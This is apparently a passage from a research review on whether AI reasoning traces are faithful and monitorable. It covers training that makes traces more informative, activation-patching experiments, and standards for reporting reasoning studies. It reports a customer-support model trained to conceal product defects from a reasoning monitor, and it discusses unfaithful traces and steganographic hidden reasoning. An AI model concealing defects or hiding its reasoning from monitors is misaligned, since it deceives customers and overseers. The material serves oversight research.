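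The third test model was another version of GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a customer-support agent. Researchers had trained it on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor that would read its reasoning. The new training cut the rate at which it denied known defects from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

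The method also improved monitoring of a 7-billion-parameter version of R1 whose traces nobody had degraded. Two monitors read the beginning of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points on three sets of harmful requests.

These results all come from artificial cases or fairly small models. Anwar and colleagues have not yet shown that the gains carry over to stronger agents whose traces have become uninformative during ordinary development, or that the gains last through later training.

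### Whether an informative trace is a faithful one

The reward most closely matches one sense of faithfulness, whether the answer depends on the trace. A trace gets no reward if the model would have produced the same output after any other trace. Anwar and colleagues checked this dependence separately by sampling continuations from successively longer parts of each trace. On GPQA Diamond, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%. However, the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, and the traces had become about 60% longer, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage. The evidence is somewhat better for the model trained to write short traces, where influential passages also became more frequent relative to trace length.

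More information about the output doesn't guarantee more information about the property a monitor cares about. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper on the same objective, splits the total into two parts:

information about the output = information about the property + information about everything else in the output.

A trace might contain 1 bit of information about whether code cheats and 2 bits about its other features. Training could raise the total from 3 bits to 4 while the information about cheating fell to half a bit. In the paper's experiments, the total and the monitors' accuracy generally rose together, but the training objective doesn't require this.

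The trace's link to the model's internal computation is weaker still. A trace predicts the output very well even when the model states its conclusion in the first line and then invents an argument for it. In the tests on harmful requests, a probe of the activations also predicted safety better than either monitor did, both before and after training. The probe had the advantage of learning from labelled examples, but the result suggests that the activations held relevant information that the monitors did not get from the text.

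Guan and colleagues argue that a monitor doesn't need a completely faithful trace. A model that multiplies two long numbers may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a reader who knows this can still follow the calculation. But the argument works only when the reader can fill the gap, and a reader can't work out from general knowledge that a model chose option B because a professor preferred it.

The mutual-information reward doesn't address that omission either, because it compares traces written for the same prompt. If the professor's remark leads the model to B in every sample, B is about equally likely after each trace, so the reward is close to zero for all of them, including any that mention the professor.

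## Experiments that would show whether visible reasoning is only surface

A trace can predict a model's output well without helping to produce it. Whether it helps depends on where the model keeps its working state, the intermediate results that later steps need. Under the text hypothesis, the model keeps them in the words. In a running sum, for example, it would write "12", read it back and add 9 to get 21. Under the shared hypothesis, some results are in the words and others only in the activations. Under the surface hypothesis, the meaning of the words doesn't affect the result, so the model would reach 21 whatever number it wrote.

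*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) divides the question differently, into three hypotheses: that the reasoning happens mainly in the visible text, that it happens mainly in a sequence of internal states, with the text as "only a partial interface", or that most of the benefit comes from extra computation in any form. Wang treats the second as the best default assumption. It is compatible with both the shared and the surface hypothesis, since a partial interface may still affect the answer. The third is one way the surface hypothesis could be true, because a trace gives the model more forward passes regardless of its content.

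### The strongest case for each hypothesis

The text hypothesis has the best theoretical support, because a standard transformer has to write down results when a chain of dependent steps is long enough. Wang finds the hypothesis most convincing when a task forces the answer to depend on the trace, for example when a separate program executes the written steps.

Ordinary traces can also control what a model does. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), researchers altered the traces of a navigation model. Its score fell from 72.1 to 11.8 out of 100 when they substituted a fixed trace that didn't match the scene, and to 16.8 when they randomly reversed the directions in the model's own trace. The model scored 73.5 without any trace, so a trace can determine a model's decision even when the model doesn't need it.

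The best evidence for the shared hypothesis is that activations can hold conclusions the text doesn't state, and that writing changes how the model uses them. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models an order's status and a rule, such as that an agent may cancel an order only if its status is pending. Li then changed the status from pending to shipped, but updated only the cached activations for the status itself. The models still acted on the old status, because they had already worked out the decision while reading the prompt and stored it at later tokens, such as punctuation marks. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, the same update was enough to correct the decision, apparently because the model went back to the status as it wrote. This effect varied a lot between models.

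In another test, Li kept the status the same and changed one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Copying the activations from the later tokens transferred the whole reversal, while copying those at the changed word transferred none of it. The later tokens therefore stored the decision, not just a copy of the status. The survey by Pan and colleagues also describes models whose internal state stayed correct even when their written steps were noisy or incomplete.

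Experiments that change a model's activations without asking for a trace support the surface hypothesis. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers adjusted one or a few internal features as six models began to answer. The models became about as accurate as when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and their outputs were shorter, though shorter outputs can still contain reasoning steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that adjusting one hidden state per question led to the right answer more often than full traces did. The adjusted model still wrote out steps when a question required them, which fits the shared hypothesis better.

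Activations can also contain information that the text lacks. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe used the activations from the first step of a solution to predict whether the solution would succeed. It ranked a successful trace above an unsuccessful one 79% of the time, about 20 percentage points more often than a simple classifier that used the words of that step. The paper's title describes this signal as "diagnostic, not causal", so the result is weak evidence that the model reasons with the signal.

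### Keeping the amount of computation equal

Wang argues that most experiments can't choose between these explanations because they change several things at once. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems without a trace, 80% with one and 70% with filler of the same length. Filler adds 30 points without meaningful words, so only 10 points of the trace's 40-point gain depend on its content. Without the filler test, the whole gain would appear to come from the content.

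Wang therefore proposes six conditions:

- the model without any intervention
- a change to a meaningful step in the text
- text of the same length without that content
- a targeted change to the activations
- a comparable but untargeted change to the activations
- extra computation with no targeted change to text or activations.

Researchers should also measure when the answer can first be decoded from the model's activations, and say in advance which result would count against their favoured hypothesis.

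*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) shows why the controls matter. It describes a chess model trained to reason in hidden states with a method based on COCONUT. After reinforcement learning, 61% of the model's moves were legal. Replacing the hidden states with zeros cut this to 9%, but replacing them with one fixed vector, or adding random noise of a matching size, made no detectable difference, and removing them altogether lowered performance only slightly. The zeros probably disrupted the model in some way unrelated to its reasoning. Without the other tests, the drop to 9% would have suggested that the model depended on the content of its hidden states.

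Wang compared methods that change the text, methods that change the activations and methods that add computation, using three open models and the same total compute for each method.

| Task | Best kind of method | Lead over the next best |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Platinum (school mathematics) | Changing activations | 1.9 points |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | Changing text | 2.3 |
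| MATH (competition mathematics) | Adding computation | 3.4 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On GSM8K-Platinum, keeping a selected activation pattern and corrupting the text gave 4.9 points higher accuracy than keeping the text and removing the pattern. On HotpotQA, keeping the pattern and corrupting the text gave 1.9 points lower accuracy than the reverse.

The design of the tests partly determined these results. In the HotpotQA test, the search for information depended on the model's written plan, so the text was bound to affect the result. The MATH test used a checker to rank candidate solutions, which favours methods that produce many of them. GSM8K-Platinum is the only standard benchmark in the study that represents ordinary reasoning, and a lead of 1.9 points there is weak evidence for treating activations as the default explanation for all tasks. The more useful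 finding is that the best explanation changes with the task even when the amount of computation is equal.

### What each hypothesis predicts

| Test | Text hypothesis | Shared hypothesis | Surface hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The answer changes if a needed result is missing | The answer changes for some missing results | The answer stays the same if enough computation remains |
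| Reword it without changing its meaning | No change | Little change | No change |
| Replace it with filler of equal length | The benefit disappears | Part of the benefit remains | Most of the benefit remains |
| Read the answer early from the activations | Possible only when the text has almost reached it | Partial results appear before the text states them | Possible well before the text reaches it |
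| Give the trace to another model | The other model gains | The other model gains less than the first one did | The other model gains no more than it would from filler |

Rewording a trace without changing its meaning does little to distinguish the hypotheses. The test is much more useful when paired with an edit that changes the meaning, because only the surface hypothesis predicts that neither edit will affect the answer. Cutting a trace short removes both words and forward passes, so the experimenter should replace the missing part with filler to keep the number of passes the same. A model may also fit different hypotheses on different tasks, as R1 seems to do on easy and hard exam questions.

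Giving one model's trace to another looks like a direct test of whether the text carries the state. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after reading as little as 20% of a 32-billion-parameter model's trace, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters began to solve problems it had previously failed. The smaller model could also use traces from GPT-OSS-20B, which belongs to a different family. In *CoT-X* (2025), traces transferred better within a family than between families, and Qwen3 models benefited more from R1's traces than R1 models did from Qwen3's.

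These results show that the text contains something another model can use, but not that the first model used it. A model that had computed the answer before it started writing could still write out a helpful solution.

The second model may also copy the answer from the trace. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) found that copying explained most of the transfer on AIME, a mathematics competition, when the second model had to answer immediately. On MMLU-Pro, the second model's own ability mattered more. A fair test would cut off the trace before the answer appears and compare the second model's score with its score after filler of the same length.

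### Separating the words from the cache

A more decisive test would measure how much of a known influence, such as the professor's remark, reaches the answer through the written reasoning and how much through the cached activations. The design below is a proposal, though published studies have carried out parts of it.

The difficulty is that a transformer reads earlier words only through the cache, so different words always bring different activations. But the experimenter can choose which prompt the model attends to when it computes the cache for a given set of words. This makes it possible to vary the two separately:

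1. Ask a model many multiple-choice questions, once with the remark that a professor favours a wrong option, B, and once without it. Save a trace from each version.
2. Compute the activations for each trace twice, once after the prompt with the remark and once after the neutral prompt.
3. Place each set of cached activations after the neutral prompt and have the model answer immediately.

The table gives invented rates at which the model might answer B.

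| | Cache computed with the remark | Cache computed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace written with the remark | 70% | 50% |
| Trace written without it | 35% | 20% |

The total effect is 50 points, from 20% to 70%. Changing the words adds 30 points when the cache is neutral and 35 when it isn't, for an average of 32.5. Changing the cache adds 15 or 20 points, depending on the words, for an average of 17.5. In this example, about two thirds of the effect passes through the words and one third through the activations.

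If the words accounted for all of the influence, both figures in the top row would be 70% and both in the bottom row 20%. If the words had no influence, both figures in the left column would be 70% and both in the right column 20%.

The model could also read the professor's remark directly when it answers. None of the four conditions allows this, because the prompt is neutral by then. If the rate were 78% with the remark in place throughout, this direct reading would account for the other 8 points.

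Macar and colleagues tested one of these conditions by moving traces written with a hint into a prompt without it. The words stayed the same, the model recomputed the cache, and the hinted answer became more common. But they chose traces that had ended in the hinted answer, and a trace that reached that answer without a hint would probably also have made it more common. The proposed design avoids this problem by using all the traces, whatever their answers.

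*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) isolates the cache's effect by using traces that consist only of dots. The researchers gave a model systems of equations and replaced the cached activations at the dots with those from a different problem. The answer changed in 34.7% of cases, although the visible text was identical. The model gave the other problem's answer in only 6.4% of cases, so when the swap changed the answer, it usually disrupted the original calculation without replacing it with the other one.

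### An influence that the trace needs but doesn't mention

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published version in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from patient records and kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a trace, so the trace could not be justifying an answer the model already had.

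They then removed single details from the records. They estimated that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers, and an entry about the thyroid hormone thyroxine at least 24%. The traces almost never used either detail as a reason. This weakens the argument that a trace becomes informative once a model needs it. For example, a model may need the trace to interpret laboratory results without needing to write about the patient's sex.

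Bürger and colleagues tested how the details influenced the answer. They took traces written with one detail missing from the prompt, then put that detail back. They stopped each trace at the earliest point after which the model's forced answer no longer changed. The table shows how much of the detail's total effect remained.

| What stayed fixed | Patient's sex | Thyroxine entry |
|---|---|---|
| Words and cached activations | 7% | 14% |
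| Words only | 8% | 22% |

Allowing the activations to change made almost no difference for the patient's sex and a small difference for thyroxine. Most of the effect disappeared when the words stayed fixed, which suggests that both details mainly influence what the model writes, even though the text doesn't present them as reasons. Normal laboratory values differ between men and women, so the model may be applying the right range without saying why.

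However, the stopping point favours this result, because by then the words already written have led the model to an answer. At an earlier stopping point, the model may not yet have done enough of the diagnosis for the detail to matter. The averages also cover only 13 patient records for sex and 14 for thyroxine, although each record had 1,000 traces.

Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become informative when a model has to devote many consecutive forward passes to the influence itself. Their experiments don't test this, but the condition is more precise than whether the task needs a trace.

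### What could distort the result

The prompt with the remark is longer, so the same trace starts at a later position. Bürger and colleagues shifted the position numbers to make the traces line up. They also found that rounding differences between short and long texts could change an answer's probability by up to about 0.1, as large as some of the effects they wanted to measure. Computing every cache from texts of equal length avoids this.

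Activations computed after a biased prompt never follow a neutral prompt in normal use, so swapping them in might disrupt the model. A suitable control would swap in activations computed after a differently worded neutral prompt. If that changed the answers as much as the biased activations did, the effect would come from the swap itself rather than the bias. The swap should also cover the whole trace, because information may be spread over many tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches activations across all the generated tokens.

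Two further choices affect how much influence the words appear to have. The experimenter should cut each trace off before the answer appears, because if a trace contains "so the answer is B", the model may just copy it. The model should also answer immediately after the swap. If it continues reasoning, the cache can influence the new words, and the experimenter would then count part of the cache's effect as an effect of the text.

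Even a large cache effect wouldn't prove hidden reasoning. The model attends to the professor's remark as it writes, so the activations may contain little more than a copy of "the professor chose B". The experiment can show that an influence passes through the activations and not just the words, but it would take probes and further interventions to establish what form that influence takes.

### Text that doesn't mean what it says

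A model can benefit from writing a trace even if the trace describes the wrong problem. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), researchers trained transformers to find paths through mazes, using traces from a search algorithm whose steps a program can check. They then replaced the traces in some training examples with traces from different mazes but kept the correct paths as the answers. A small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy. As the share increased, accuracy recovered and eventually matched or exceeded that of the model trained without swaps, even as the traces became less valid.

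The researchers conclude that the consistency of the training traces matters more than their meaning. The companion position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) adds that further training made models trained on swapped traces more accurate, while the validity of their traces stayed very low. This would be expected if the reward depends only on the answer.

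The maze results show that accuracy gains are not evidence of meaningful reasoning, but they don't show that every model ignores what its trace means. Training on swapped traces doesn't encourage a model to rely on their content, while training on valid traces does. The navigation model, for instance, did very badly when researchers reversed its written directions. Experiments have to test each model separately, because its training may determine which hypothesis is true of it.

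Text can also carry a working state that readers don't recognise. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) studied models that record the results of a hidden calculation in text that seems to be about something else. A model might compute those results internally and only copy them into the text, so recovering them from the text doesn't prove that the model used them.

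Schulz and colleagues tested this by corrupting one hidden value, the same kind of edit as changing the "12" to "13" in the running sum, and checking whether the error spread to the later values.

None of the models that had learned the task returned to the correct values when the corruption came after the first three or four steps. Some carried the error forward, as we would expect if they were reading the text. Others produced values that matched neither the correct nor the corrupted sequence, so the corruption disrupted them but did not clearly show how they used the text. Some models recomputed the correct value when the corruption came at the earliest steps.

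Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence. The corrupted text is unlike what the model would have written, so the test shows only whether the model follows the text or its internal calculation when the two disagree. As a further check, they compare accuracy with each model's accuracy without a trace.

If a model relies on encoded text, the text hypothesis is true of that model, even though its trace would mislead a reader, as the add-ten code does. Rewording the trace, as Lanham and colleagues did, can help detect a code that depends on the trace's exact wording.

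### What a study should report

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for studies that claim to measure reasoning and distinguishes three levels of evidence. A level 0 study reports only whether the final answers are right. A level 1 study also provides the traces but doesn't test them. A level 2 study checks whether the steps in the traces are valid, preferably with a program that can verify arithmetic, proofs or tool use.

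They suggest two scores for level 2:

step validity rate = average share of valid steps per trace

verified solution rate = share of traces in which every step is valid.

If one ten-step trace is entirely valid and another has one invalid step, the step validity rate is (1.0 + 0.9)/2, or 95%, but the verified solution rate is 50%. The first measures how common errors are, and the second measures how often a reader could rely on the whole argument.

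Valid steps may still not influence the answer, so Nwadike and colleagues recommend a third score, the intervention faithfulness rate. Researchers change steps that should matter, such as an intermediate number, and count how often the answer changes as expected. If four changes to a trace should affect the answer and three do, the rate for that trace is 75%.

This score is recommended but not required, so a study can reach level 2 with valid traces that the model never used. The score also has the usual weakness of editing tests, because a model may detect and correct the altered step. It needs the controls Wang proposes, since a changed answer could result from general disruption.

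Nwadike and colleagues also ask researchers to report accuracy at several limits on trace length, to show whether a model spends more effort on harder problems. If accuracy is 40%, 60%, 80% and 80% at four limits, the summary score is the average, 65%. A model that reached 80% only at the longest limit would score lower. Researchers should also state these limits, the sampling settings and any tools the model could use.

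Nwadike and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a program that generates new problems, a shared checker and a fixed format for the intermediate steps. New problems make it harder for a model to succeed by memorising the test, and a shared checker lets researchers compare results across studies. They would describe a benchmark that can't support such checks as a measure of task performance, not as strong evidence of reasoning.
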